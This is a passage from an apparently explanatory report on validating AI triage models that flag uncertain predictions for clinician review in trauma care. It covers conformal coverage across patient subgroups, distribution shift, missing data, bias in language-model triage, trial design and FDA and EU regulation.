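The results for tuberculosis were mixed. The researchers tested CoDoC on chest X-rays from Bangladesh, combining radiologists with five commercial models. CoDoC reduced false alarms for three of the models but did not improve on the two most accurate.

They then checked whether any rule based on the score could have helped those two. The rule could use up to ten separate ranges of scores, and they trained it on the test answers, which overstates its performance but gives an upper limit. Even then, the rule gained almost nothing. A trauma service could run the same check on its own data before it hires any reviewers. If the upper limit is barely better than the model alone, flags based on the model's score won't help, although a flag for missing readings or one that leads the crew to ask new questions still might.

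All of these were simulations that used readers' past decisions. None of the readers knew that a model had deferred to them, so the gains could shrink if readers who know this react as the clinicians in the respiratory failure study did.

A rule that uses only the score also treats the woman in the kitchen and the young man with the rare bone disease the same, since both have a 20% risk. *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis* (Liu, Gallego and Barbieri, 2022) added an uncertainty estimate to a learned rule. For fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays, this method reached the same accuracy score while deferring 36% of patients instead of 69%. Fewer flags would mean shorter queues and perhaps less fatigue.

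The method works best when people and models have different strengths. In *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist*, radiologists were better at recognising cirrhosis and the model was better at recognising early liver scarring. Dividing the work between them reduced the need for radiologists' assessments by 74 to 92%. Trauma researchers would have to find out whether clinicians and severity models also have different strengths, for instance in judging how badly older people are injured after a fall.

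### The data a trauma service would need

Trauma registries record patients' injuries and destinations, but not what a remote reviewer would have decided. A service would have to collect a large number of those decisions.

CoDoC improved on both the model and the clinicians in one American dataset after training on only 26 women with cancer, but so few cases give unreliable estimates of where clinicians go wrong. If trauma reviewers miss 15% of severe injuries, 1,000 reviews of ordinary ambulance patients would include about 31 severe injuries and five misses. Finding 50 misses would take about 10,750 reviews, or more than 700 hours at four minutes each.

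Developers can reduce this by choosing past patients with known outcomes and including a much larger share of severely injured patients than usual. The calculation still works because it handles severely injured patients and others separately. But reviewers who notice that a third of their patients are badly hurt may start to expect severe injuries and send more people to the trauma centre than they would at work.

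The reviews must also cover patients whom the current system doesn't flag. Otherwise the developers can't learn how reviewers would have done on those patients, or find out that the rule has been flagging the wrong group. If reviewers will be able to question the crew once the system is running, they also need to do so when the training data is collected. The written record won't show that the woman has been repeating herself if nobody asked her daughter, so a rule trained on written records could predict that reviewers would add nothing for patients like her.

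## Check the flags in new hospitals, patient groups and incomplete records

Clinicians review only the cases that a system flags. The flags may work for most patients but not for older people who fall, or they may not work at another hospital that adopts the system. In either case, the overall figures may hardly change, and nobody will check the patients whose injury severity the system misjudges.

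### How an average hides a failing group

The guarantee from label-by-label conformal prediction is an average over all severely injured patients, and it holds only if new patients resemble the calibration patients. In this invented example, the system meets a 95% target:

| | Severely injured | "Severe" wrongly ruled out | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older people who fell | 200 | 40 | 80% |
| Everyone else | 800 | 10 | 98.75% |
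| All | 1,000 | 50 | 95% |

The system wrongly rules out severe injury in 50 patients, 40 of whom are older people who fell. Their prediction sets contain only "not severe", so the system doesn't flag them.

The overall figure also changes with the mix of patients. Suppose that in a retirement town, half of the severely injured patients are older people who fell. Overall coverage there is:

0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 98.75% = 89.4%

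The system performs exactly as before in both groups, but the town has more older people who fall, and the system handles them badly. A separate cut-off for these patients would deal with this, though it would also flag more of them.

### Confident errors about rare conditions

Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026) tested whether flagging helps with 25 medical conditions in intensive care patients in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*. The models used hospital records, chest X-rays or both. The main model, MedFuse, had an average calibration error of 2.08 percentage points, but the error was 49.20 points among patients who had the condition.

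Withholding the uncertain predictions lowered the area under the curve, when it should have raised it. The area averaged 0.705 across flagging thresholds, compared with 0.739 when the model made predictions for every patient. Part of this drop may come from the measure itself, which becomes unstable because very few of the most confident predictions are for patients who have the condition. But the results were worst for the conditions with the largest errors among affected patients, and two other models that combined records with X-rays had the same pattern.

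The overconfidence that the researchers describe is only part of the problem. A large calibration error among affected patients can also mean that the model doesn't distinguish them from everyone else, which recalibration won't fix. For example, a model that gives everyone the average risk of severe injury, say 3%, is perfectly calibrated overall. Among the severely injured patients alone, it gives "not severe" a 97% probability and is wrong every time, so its calibration error in that group is 97 percentage points. Temperature scaling, a form of recalibration, left MedFuse's score unchanged at 0.705. Training that gave more weight to patients with rare conditions raised it to 0.764, but the gains varied between conditions and were rarely statistically significant.

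The flagging rule probably contributed too. It measured uncertainty by how close a prediction was to 50%, so it treated a patient with an 8% risk as a fairly clear negative. The 5% to 50% band in the earlier example would flag that patient.

*Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains* reports a similar weakness in images of the digestive tract. When the model classified only the quarter of images where its confidence was highest, accuracy rose from 68.3% to 85.2%, but most of the gain came from normal images. Among the images it classified, the model still missed almost four in ten abnormal ones (61.1% sensitivity).

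### Later patients and different hospitals

The intensive care models failed on patients from the same source as their training data. Distribution shift, where new patients differ from those in the training data, can cause further errors. For example, OSISP's low predictions were too low when researchers tested it in Norway.

OwnYourAI's *Conformal selective prediction with cost aware deferral for safe clinical triage*, a vendor's summary of a study by Kwon and Kim (2026), describes a system for detecting sepsis early. The system recalibrates its probabilities, builds conformal prediction sets and passes patients with uncertain predictions to a clinician. Kwon and Kim chose the threshold that gave the lowest expected penalty on held-out patients, with missed sepsis penalised far more than a false alarm or a review.

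On patients like those in the training data, the system gave predictions for 80% and made 49.6% fewer errors among them, close to CRS-Triage's result at the same share. On patients from a different period, expected cost was 25.1% higher, although coverage fell by only 2.7 percentage points. Giving more weight to the calibration patients most like the new ones reduced that drop to 1.8 points. Using separate cut-offs for men and women reduced it from 2.7 to 2.2 points and left a 1.4-point gap between the sexes.

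Coverage counts every error equally, so it can barely change even when harm rises sharply. In the earlier comparison, System A's errors had a total harm score of 58. If it missed two more severe injuries among its 1,000 patients, that score would rise by 34% to 78, but coverage would fall by only 0.2 percentage points.

OwnYourAI calls the 25.1% increase acceptable for a monitored system. That depends on how much of the increase came from missed sepsis and how much from extra reviews, which the summary doesn't report. It also omits the number of patients and the exact penalties. The result supports measuring cost after a shift, but it is a poor guide to how much cost would rise in a trauma system.

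Two studies from other fields had larger losses of coverage, and the systems reacted very differently:

- **Skin lesions:** In *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage Under Cross-Device Domain Shift*, coverage fell from 90.4% to 84.2% on images from another dataset. The system became more cautious and answered for 11.5% of cases instead of 32.4%. Even so, the error rate among answered cases rose from 2.1% to 7.0%.
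- **Pancreatic cancer:** *A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification* tried four conformal methods on tumours from a new group of patients. All aimed for 95% coverage, and none got above about 85%, even with a correction for the shift. The method with the highest coverage gave a single answer for every tumour and flagged none.

A sudden rise in flags would have warned staff about the skin-lesion system. The pancreatic system would have given them no such warning.

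Another approach is to withhold predictions for unfamiliar patients. COMPOSER, a sepsis model from 2021, keeps one set of past patients with sepsis and another without. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* explains that the model makes a prediction only if a statistical test finds that the new patient fits the training data. A similar test could flag the young man with the rare bone disease. It would probably pass the 82-year-old who fell in her kitchen, because she resembles thousands of past patients, most of whom had no severe injury.

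### Missing measurements

The CRS-Triage tests deleted readings at random, but crews leave gaps in ambulance records for particular reasons, and these differ between services.

You, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift*, studied this problem using predictions of death in hospital for 106,488 intensive care patients at 82 hospitals. They found the measurement whose recording varied most between hospitals, grouped patients by whether staff had recorded it, and calculated a separate cut-off for each group. They then tested the cut-offs at other hospitals and measured how far coverage was from the 90% target in the worse group. With logistic regression, separate cut-offs reduced this gap from 4.0 to 2.1 percentage points on average. With boosted trees, the kind of model most trauma researchers use, the gap fell only from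 2.9 to 2.6 points.

When You and colleagues looked at each hospital separately, the gains shrank for all the models, and for boosted trees, separate cut-offs did worse than a single one. Combining hospitals had hidden this in two ways. First, errors in opposite directions cancel out. If coverage of patients with no blood pressure reading is 82% at one hospital and 98% at another of the same size, the combined figure is exactly the 90% target. Second, the combined figure for each group comes mostly from hospitals where that group is common, so a hospital with few such patients can do badly with little effect on that figure.

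In an earlier version of their work, You and colleagues found that coverage was 90% overall but only 82% in one group with few missing measurements. Perhaps staff measure more when a patient worries them, and those patients are harder to predict. A trauma service should therefore check complete records as well as incomplete ones.

### Recalibrate on local patients

A hospital can also set its own thresholds using local patients with known outcomes. Researchers tried this at Massachusetts General Hospital with an existing model that looks for bleeding and other serious abnormalities on head CT scans. Their method sorts scans into low-risk, high-risk and uncertain groups, and lets the hospital choose how often the low-risk and high-risk answers must be right:

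1. Run the model on local scans with known findings.
2. For each possible cut-off, count the errors among the scans the model would answer.
3. Calculate the highest error rate that is still plausible, given the number of scans.
4. Choose a cut-off that keeps this rate within the hospital's limit, and leave the other scans unanswered.

The researchers set accuracy targets of 90% for high-risk answers and 95% for low-risk answers. With these targets, the model left 14% of scans unanswered and raised 8 false alarms. It would have raised 233 false alarms if it had answered every scan with the same accuracy in the low-risk group. Radiologists would still have to read the unanswered scans.

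In one test, the low-risk answers fell short of their promised target. The test used a separate set of 827 scans that a senior neuroradiologist had labelled with particular care. The researchers think the routine reports used for the calibration labels had missed some abnormalities, which made the low-risk group look safer than it was. Trauma services face the same danger because injury scores can also be too low.

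A 95% accuracy target for low-risk answers would also be far too weak for trauma. At the English rate of 31 severe injuries per 1,000 patients, a system could meet it by calling everyone low-risk. Suppose a service gives low-risk answers to 800 of every 1,000 patients and wants those answers to miss no more than 5% of all severe injuries. That allows about 1.5 misses per 800 low-risk answers, so about 99.8% of them must be right. To show this with 95% confidence, the service would need to check about 1,550 low-risk patients and find no misses, or about 2,450 and find only one.

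Recalibration can even make a system more dangerous. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift*, took models that predict death within two years from lung cancer and applied them to 123 new patients, 28 of whom died. They shifted all the predictions by the same amount in log-odds so that the average matched the local death rate. They then used a single conformal cut-off for both outcomes, with a 90% target. For the model based on clinical data, the results were:

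| | Before the shift | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Overall coverage | 91.7% | 91.0% |
| Patients sent for review | 100% | 42.5% |
| Patients who died but were cleared without review | 0% | 39.0% |

A manager who looked only at coverage and workload would have seen the change as an improvement. A trauma service could make the same mistake if it adjusted OSISP for a lower local rate of severe injury but kept a single cut-off.

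Label-by-label cut-offs avoid this problem. A shift in log-odds keeps patients in the same order, so if the service recalculates the cut-offs afterwards, it flags the same patients as before. In the lung cancer test, these cut-offs cleared only 1.7% of the patients who died, but they sent 95.6% of all patients for review. The calibration sample of 31 patients contained about seven deaths on average, and at a 90% target the method needs at least nine before it can rule death out. Increasing the sample to 61 patients reduced reviews only to 85%. These figures are rough because the samples were so small. For a second model, based on scans, the shift made almost no difference.

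### Biased errors without a flag

Some errors come from how staff describe a patient. UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026) describes a study by Jarrett and colleagues, who used emergency department records from two American hospitals. They paired patients who seemed equally ill on arrival, only one of whom later deteriorated, and asked three language models which patient should be seen first. Given neutral clinical information, the models chose the right patient well above chance. The researchers then added one detail to the record, such as a history of frequent visits.

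*Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (Alexander, 2026), a news report on the same study, lists a total of 221,556 comparisons covering 18 kinds of detail. In up to 9.4% of comparisons, describing the patient as a frequent visitor made the model switch away from the one who later deteriorated. A history of psychiatric emergencies did so in up to 9.5%. Stigmatising wording always did more harm than neutral wording, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. Adding race, language or insurance status caused no consistent harm.

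The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of wording, because one pair contrasted "opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy" with "active IV drug use, heroin, last use today", which differ in medical facts as well as tone. But the models still gave lower priority to patients who went on to deteriorate, whichever difference caused it.

Neither account reports how confident the models were when they changed their answers. A model that has learned that frequent visitors are rarely in danger may give a wrong answer with high confidence, and so go unflagged. A reviewer may also miss the error, since UT Southwestern notes a similar pattern in human triage.

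The bias can also affect a boosted-tree classifier that doesn't use the notes as input. Suppose the woman in the kitchen has called an ambulance four times this year, and a tired crew examines her less carefully. If they don't record a suspected head injury, her record looks ordinary and the classifier returns a low risk with no flag.

Developers can test a language model for this directly by running each record twice, once as written and once with the label removed or reworded, and flagging the patient if the answer changes. Language models need this test even if they cope well with poor data. Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026) found in *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* that language models were more robust than conventional models to missing data and distribution shift in emergency triage, but they examined bias by sex and race as a separate question.

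### A checking procedure

Developers rarely publish enough to show whether a triage model will work elsewhere. Ashour and El-Banna (2026), in *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, reviewed 27 studies of triage technology and found little external validation and incomplete reporting of calibration. They call for checks of calibration in subgroups before routine use. For a trauma service, a reasonable procedure would be:

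1. **Collect local records.** Include patients taken to every hospital in the region, not only to trauma centres, and link them to injury scores.
2. **Divide them into three samples.** Use one to recalibrate the model, another to set the cut-offs and the last to test the result. Li and colleagues used the same division.
3. **Count the severe injuries missed without a flag.** Do this separately by age, sex, mechanism of injury, hospital and whether each vital sign is missing. Check older people who fell as a group of their own.
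4. **Report the flagged share and over-triage** for the same groups.
5. **Check calibration among flagged patients.** Zitnik Lab's *Act or Defer* points out that deferred patients are harder than average, so a guarantee for all patients may not hold for them. Reviewers will see the predicted risks of these patients in particular.
6. **Repeat the check** at fixed intervals, and whenever the service changes its forms, equipment or area.

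A service needs about 800 records to have a 90% chance of finding the 19 severely injured patients required to set cut-offs at a 5% error rate.

The test sample has to be much larger. Suppose the service judges each group on 50 severely injured patients and acts if the system misses six or more of them without flagging them. If the true miss rate is 5%, this rule raises a false alarm about 4% of the time. If the rate is 20%, as for the older people in the first example, the rule detects the problem about 95% of the time, but if the rate is 10%, it does so only 38% of the time. If older people who fell make up a fifth of severe injuries, finding 50 of them takes about 8,000 ambulance records.

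Testing many groups also produces more false alarms. With ten independent groups, the chance that at least one fails by bad luck is about 32%. The service should name the most important groups in advance. If a group fails unexpectedly, the service should confirm the failure on new patients and stop giving low-risk answers for that group in the meantime.

Injury scores may take months to arrive, so staff also need a warning that doesn't depend on them. *The dashboard says "perfect"*, a study of attacks on computer networks, uses the number of withheld predictions as such a warning. If a trauma system normally flags 20% of 1,000 patients a week, the weekly figure will usually vary between 17.5% and 22.5% by chance. A week at 27% would need an explanation. A normal week is only weak evidence that the system still works, because a system can lose coverage without flagging more cases, as the pancreatic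 system did.

The service should agree its responses before the system starts:

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| Predicted risks are wrong, but the model ranks patients as well as before | Recalibrate, recalculate the cut-offs and test on new patients |
| One group has six or more unflagged misses in 50 | Stop low-risk answers for that group until new cut-offs pass the test |
| The flagged share leaves its usual range | Look for faulty equipment, changed forms or a new mix of patients, and check outcomes early |
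| Several groups fail, or the model ranks patients much less well | Switch the system off and return to ordinary triage |

Stopping low-risk answers for older people who fall would send reviewers more patients than they could take. Most of them would have to go back to ordinary triage, which already misses most severe injuries in the oldest patients.

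## Validate the whole system before it influences care

Past records let developers check the model, the flags and the reviewers one at a time. They can't show how the three work together on a busy night, when a reviewer may answer too late and a crew may overlook a flag. Only live patients can show that, so a service should start with tests in which the system's mistakes can't hurt anyone:

| Stage | Model | Flag | Reviewer |
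|---|---|---|---|
| External validation | Ranks patients well and gives accurate risks in a new service | Catches most of the model's misses there | Does better than the model on flagged past cases |
| Silent trial | Copes with live, incomplete records | Produces no more cases than reviewers can handle | Decides well before the crew has to leave |
| Small supervised use | Gets correct data from crews | Prompts crews to ask for a review | Gives advice that crews follow |
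| Controlled trial | Helps crews miss fewer severe injuries than usual | Leaves crews as careful as before with unflagged patients | Improves decisions at full workload |
| Monitoring | Still gives accurate risks | Still catches most of the model's misses | Stays accurate and quick |

Few trauma models get past the first stage. *Decision support by machine learning systems for acute management* reviewed 36 studies of machine learning in severely injured patients published between 2000 and 2020, and only two were prospective.

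### External validation

External validation means running the finished system on patients from a service that supplied none of its training data. Developers should freeze the model, the thresholds and the routing rules beforehand, because changing any of them changes which patients get a review. The Norwegian test of OSISP and the Utrecht test of the Dutch model evaluated only the models, without flags or reviewers.

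General emergency care has similar gaps. In an October 2026 review of 27 triage studies, Ashour and El-Banna found little external validation and patchy reporting of calibration. They could pool only four studies of critical illness in adults. The combined area under the curve was 0.874, and they estimate that it would probably fall between 0.80 and 0.92 in a new setting. They also projected that AI-assisted triage might avoid 12 to 38 missed cases of critical illness per 10,000 visits but cause 45 to 120 extra false alarms. They calculated those figures from assumed thresholds and illness rates, and nobody has observed them in a hospital.

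TRIPOD+AI, a 27-item checklist published in 2024, sets out what a study of a prediction model should report. The items cover where the patients came from, how the researchers defined the outcome, chose the sample size and handled missing data, and how well the model performed, including its calibration and any differences between groups of patients. A study of a bad model can follow the whole checklist, but readers will be able to tell that the model is bad. No item specifically covers flags, so developers should also report the share of predictions flagged and the number of severe injuries the model missed without raising a flag.

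### How many patients a test needs

Suppose a service wants to show that the model misses fewer than 5% of the severely injured patients it doesn't flag. If the true miss rate were 5%, the chance of seeing no misses among 59 such patients would be:

0.95⁵⁹ = 4.8%

A run of 59 without a miss would therefore be unlikely at a miss rate of 5% or more, and the service can say with 95% confidence that the rate is lower. In the earlier worked example, 110 of 1,000 patients were severely injured and unflagged, or 11%, so finding 59 of them takes about 540 patients. At the English rate of severe injury, with the same share flagged, only about 2% of patients would qualify. Each miss makes the test longer:

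| Misses found | Severely injured, unflagged patients needed | All patients, if 11% qualify | All patients, if 2% qualify |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 540 | 2,950 |
| 1 | 93 | 850 | 4,650 |
| 2 | 124 | 1,130 | 6,200 |
| 6 | 234 | 2,130 | 11,700 |

The smallest test is a poor choice because a good system will often fail it. A system with a true miss rate of 2% has only a 30% chance of no misses among 59 patients. The model in the worked example missed 5 of 110, or 4.5%, which meets the target, but at that rate it would pass only about 6% of the time. A test with 234 patients that allows up to six misses gives the 2% system about an 80% chance of passing.

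The service has to choose in advance how many patients to test. If it starts with 59, finds a miss and extends the test to 93, then finds another and extends it to 124, it gets several chances to pass and the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

A passing test result also doesn't show how often clinicians miss severe injuries in the flagged patients. In the worked example, the careful reviewers missed 9 of the 60 severely injured patients passed to them. Another 5 were missed among the 110 who weren't flagged, so the whole system missed 14 of 170, or 8.2%. A service that wants under-triage below 5% has to test the whole system's rate separately.

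### The silent trial

In a silent trial, the system runs on live patients, but the staff treating them don't see its output. Developers learn whether data arrive in time, how many flags come in at the busiest hours, and what happens when a crew leaves half the form blank. The Dutch team plans to study the effect of missing data while introducing its new model, according to *Development and external validation of a novel prediction model*. A silent trial could answer much of that question before any crew relied on the model.

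Reviewers should take part in the silent trial too. A clinician who isn't treating the patient can review each flagged case as it comes in, choose a destination and record the time. Otherwise the trial leaves out the clinician review part of the system. Because this reviewer can't question the crew without influencing them, the trial will probably underestimate what reviewers can contribute. The protocol also needs a rule for intervening when a reviewer thinks a patient is in danger.

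Veeva's *Prospective validation of the ShockMatrix hemorrhage predictive model* describes a French study of a model that predicts severe bleeding. The study has a good way of collecting clinicians' predictions to compare with the model's. When a pre-alert call comes in, staff use a smartphone to record the model's ten inputs and the trauma leader's own prediction. The trauma registry later supplies the outcome. Staff have to record the trauma leader's prediction at the time, because nobody can reconstruct it honestly once the outcome is known.

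Such a comparison may show that adding human judgment does not improve accuracy. At seven New York hospitals, more than 500 nurses predicted which emergency patients would need admission, and a model did the same for nearly 50,000 visits. Combining the two was not significantly more accurate than the model alone, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI can boost triage efficiency in emergency departments, Mount Sinai finds*. That result is an average over all patients, so nurses could still have been better than the model on the cases where it was least sure. A silent trial of flagging should report those cases separately.

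At 30 injured patients an hour, a region would have 11,700 in about 16 days. The trial should run much longer than that to cover icy pavements, summer motorcycling and staff holidays. The injury scores will take months to arrive anyway.

### Small supervised use

Next, a few crews use the system while a senior clinician checks every case, including the unflagged ones. Crews can always overrule the system, and the service decides beforehand what would require turning it off.

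DECIDE-AI, a 2022 reporting guideline, covers this stage. It includes items on who the users were, how the researchers trained them, how the system fitted into their work, how often they followed its advice, what errors and harms occurred, and whether anyone changed the system during the study. A triage study should cover both crews and reviewers when reporting these items.

The Dutch TraumaTriage App shows how much early live use can uncover. Crews in two ambulance services used it between 2017 and 2019. It recommended a higher-level trauma centre if either the model or the crew member favoured one. *Accuracy of Prehospital Triage of Adult Patients With Traumatic Injuries* linked 597 of its recommendations to hospital records:

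| | App favoured a higher-level centre | App favoured the nearest centre |
|---|---|---|
| Severely injured | 60 | 0 |
| Not severely injured | 376 | 161 |
| Crew went to a higher-level centre | 219 | 34 |

The app missed none of the 60 severely injured patients. With no misses, 59 such patients are enough to put the miss rate below 5%, but only if the sample is representative. Crews mostly used the app when they were in doubt and often forgot to send the result, so these 597 patients may not represent the rest. The app also favoured a higher-level centre for 70% of the patients without severe injuries, so it should miss very few patients with them.

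Crews disregarded half of the app's recommendations to go to a higher-level centre, which affected 217 patients. Nine of them were severely injured, so under-triage was 15% in a group where following the app would have produced none. The other 208 had no severe injury, so crews avoided about 23 unnecessary journeys for each severely injured patient they missed. If a miss is ten times as bad as an unnecessary journey, the crews' decisions did less harm than following the app would have.

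The study also found a fault in the data, because crews marked body regions on the app's diagram even when they suspected only a minor injury there. The model favoured a higher-level centre for 69.5% of patients with the crews' entries, compared with 58.3% when researchers filled in the same inputs from the ambulance records. Tests on past records could not have found this fault, because researchers had prepared the inputs.

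### Before-and-after studies

Across all 80,738 patients in the Dutch study, under-triage fell from 31.8% before the app to 26.8% after it, and over-triage stayed at about 20%. After adjustment for differences between the patients, the risk of under-triage was 15% lower (95% confidence interval 5% to 24%). Compared with the old rate, an additional 50 or so severely injured patients went straight to a higher-level centre.

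It's hard to say how much of this the app caused. About 40,000 patients travelled by ambulance after the launch, but crews sent in only 978 results, though they used the app more often than they reported. Crews also received newsletters, presentations and online training about under-triage. The researchers reasonably count these as part of the intervention, but a service that bought only the software might get a smaller benefit.

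The fall in deaths within 24 hours, from 94 to 65, needs even more caution. Redirecting about 50 patients could explain the whole fall only if better care saved more than half of them. The two groups of patients probably differed in some other way, and the odds of dying at any time in hospital hardly changed.

Taylor and colleagues' study is the main live evidence from general emergency care. Three American emergency departments introduced a tool that predicts critical illness, emergency surgery and admission, and turns these predictions into a recommended urgency level from 1 to 5. The triage nurse sees the recommendation with a short explanation and makes the decision. Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, in *AI-Based Triage Decision Support*, give the results for the 180 days before and after each launch:

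| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Low urgency (levels 4 and 5) | 23.9% | 35.4% |
| Middle urgency (level 3) | 48.8% | 39.7% |
| Median stay | 311 minutes | 292 minutes |

After adjustment, Levin and colleagues attribute about 16 of the 19 minutes saved to the tool. They also credit it with making room for 9.6% more visits. The second claim is less convincing because the months before the first launch, in May 2021, fell during the pandemic, when many people stayed away from hospitals. Levin and two co-authors work for the parent company of the tool's vendor.

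Shorter stays are a real benefit, but the study tested advice rather than the flagging of uncertain predictions. A system can always speed up a department by rating more patients as low-urgency, so for trauma the important figure would be how many of the extra patients in that group turned out to be badly hurt.

### The nearest randomised trial

Breast screening provides the best randomised evidence on using a model's score to decide how much human attention a case gets. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to either this double reading or AI-supported screening, in which software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read mammograms that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study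 shows*.

The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the final results:

| | AI-supported | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
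| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists' reading work fell by 44% with AI, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. There were 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, a ratio of 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial ruled out an increase of more than 20%, as it aimed to, but it didn't establish a decrease, so the university's headline of fewer missed cancers goes a little further than the data. The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant.

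This is strong evidence that a model's score can direct radiologists' time safely, but weak evidence for flagging in trauma, mainly because the score measures risk and a flag measures uncertainty. MASAI gave extra attention to the women with the highest risk. In trauma, a patient with a very high predicted risk should go straight to the trauma centre, and a review would only delay her. The patients who need a reviewer are those with a middling predicted risk, like the woman in the kitchen, or an unreliable one, like the young man with the rare bone disease.

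Every woman in the mammography AI group also had her images read by at least one radiologist, who could still catch a cancer the software had scored as low-risk. When a trauma patient isn't flagged, only the ambulance crew can catch a mistake, and they may have taken the missing flag as reassurance. The crew also has only minutes to act, while a mammogram can wait for a second reader.

The researchers followed all the women for two years, including those with clear results, so they could count the cancers that everyone had missed. A trauma trial similarly has to trace the patients who went to local hospitals. It also has to allow for differences in scanning between hospitals. If trauma centres scan more thoroughly, coders will find more injuries in the patients sent there, and the system will seem better at finding severe injuries than usual triage, under which some of those injuries would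 have gone uncounted. Counting deaths and urgent operations as well would help, since these depend less on how many scans a hospital does.

### A controlled trial in trauma

Randomizing individual patients to the new system would be a mistake here. Crews would apply what they learned from patients with the system to patients without it. Reviewers would also have only half their eventual workload, so the system could succeed in the trial and then fail at full launch. In the earlier queue example, doubling one reviewer's load from 6 flags an hour to 12 raised crews' average wait from 2.7 minutes to 16.

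Randomising whole ambulance services or regions is better. In a stepped-wedge trial, every region starts with usual triage and switches to the new system at a randomly chosen time, so researchers can compare each region with its own past and with regions that haven't switched yet. The Dutch researchers recommend this design for their app. MedPath's registry entry *The impact of the Trauma Triage App on prehospital trauma triage* lists such a trial as "pending", with a target of 14,976 patients. The trial covers only people with suspected moderate to severe injuries, so it would provide little evidence about unnecessary journeys by people with minor ones.

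The trial has to be large. For their before-and-after study, the Dutch researchers calculated that detecting a fall in under-triage from 25% to 20% would take 1,092 severely injured patients in each period, and they aimed for 40,000 patients in each to find them. Randomising regions raises the number, because patients in the same region tend to have similar results. For a simple trial that assigns each region to one system throughout, the multiplier is:

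1 + (severely injured patients per region − 1) × correlation within regions

With 100 severely injured patients per region and a correlation of 0.02 within regions, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.02, or about 3, so each group would need about 3,250 severely injured patients. A stepped-wedge trial can often use fewer.

Comparing the whole system with usual triage also cannot show whether the flags helped or the model alone accounts for any improvement. That would require a third group, in which crews use the model without flags. In the worked example, flagging reduced misses from 17 to 14 among 170 severely injured patients. Detecting a difference that small would take about 4,200 severely injured patients in each group even without the multiplier, or roughly 135,000 ambulance patients per group at the English rate. Few services could recruit that many. It is more practical to measure the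 effect of the flags with the simulated cases described earlier and reserve the live trial for the system as a whole.

CONSORT-AI, published in 2020, adds 14 items to the standard checklist for reporting randomised trials. Researchers should state which version of the software they used, how they handled missing or poor-quality inputs, what skills users needed, how output contributed to decisions, and what they found when they analysed the software's errors. For a flagging system, "version" should include the thresholds and the reviewers' working hours.

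A trial can use under-triage as its outcome. ReachMD's *Serious Game Training Lowered Undertriage In Trauma Triage Trial* (2026) reports that emergency physicians randomly assigned to a training game on a tablet under-triaged fewer severely injured older adults over the next year than those who had the usual education. There was no significant difference in over-triage, or in deaths and readmissions within 30 days. A flagging system with a team of reviewers costs far more than a game, so it should beat training as well as current practice.

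### What regulators require

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical software as a device unless it meets four conditions. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that the agency reissued on 29 January, explains them. The software must:

1. Not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from monitoring equipment or laboratory tests.
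2. Work from ordinary medical information about the patient or from sources such as guidelines.
3. Support a health professional's judgement without replacing or directing it.
4. Let the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

A trauma triage system fails the fourth condition. The FDA reasons that someone making a critical, time-sensitive decision is unlikely to have time to examine the basis for a recommendation, and that people over-rely on automated advice more when they are in a hurry. In one FDA example very close to triage, software that recommends a care pathway for long-term back pain can be exempt from regulation, but the same software for acute back pain after trauma can't. A model that reads continuous monitor data would also fail the first condition, although using occasional blood pressure readings wouldn't make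 it fail.

Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that the agency still hasn't defined "time-critical". There may be room to argue that software that helps a hospital plan evening staffing isn't time-critical, but there is hardly any for software that helps choose an ambulance's destination. Adding a reviewer probably wouldn't change this, because crews would still act on the unflagged predictions within minutes.

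This guidance isn't legally binding, and it covers which software counts as a device, not how much evidence a device needs. The FDA has cleared at least one prediction tool for trauma, APPRAISE-HRI, which estimates the risk of severe bleeding after an injury and comes from the same line of research as the Boston helicopter system.

In the European Union, triage software generally needs a CE mark, certifying that it meets medical device rules. This requirement has already delayed the Dutch app. *Kernpunten Advies bevordering implementatie multitraumanorm*, a summary of official Dutch advice, recommended developing the app further and obtaining the mark. After the before-and-after study came out, Skipr's *Trauma Triage App brengt traumapatiënt naar juiste traumacentrum* reported that crews weren't using the app because it needed European certification first, and that the goal was a national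 launch in January 2025. In April 2026 the developers still expected to introduce it "in the coming years".

The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems. *Artificial intelligence in trauma care* lists technical documentation, logs that let investigators trace a decision, effective human oversight, and monitoring once the product is in use. The Act names emergency patient triage as a high-risk use and separately covers AI in medical devices that need outside certification. Its original text applied the high-risk rules to named uses such as triage from 2 August 2026 and to these medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028, respectively, so a developer should confirm the current timetable before planning a launch.

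A flag could help a developer meet the oversight requirement, since it directs a person's attention to doubtful cases. But it would be weak evidence of oversight if reviewers had no time to respond or always agreed with the model. The logs should therefore record each flag, when the reviewer responded, what they advised and where the patient went.

### Monitoring after launch

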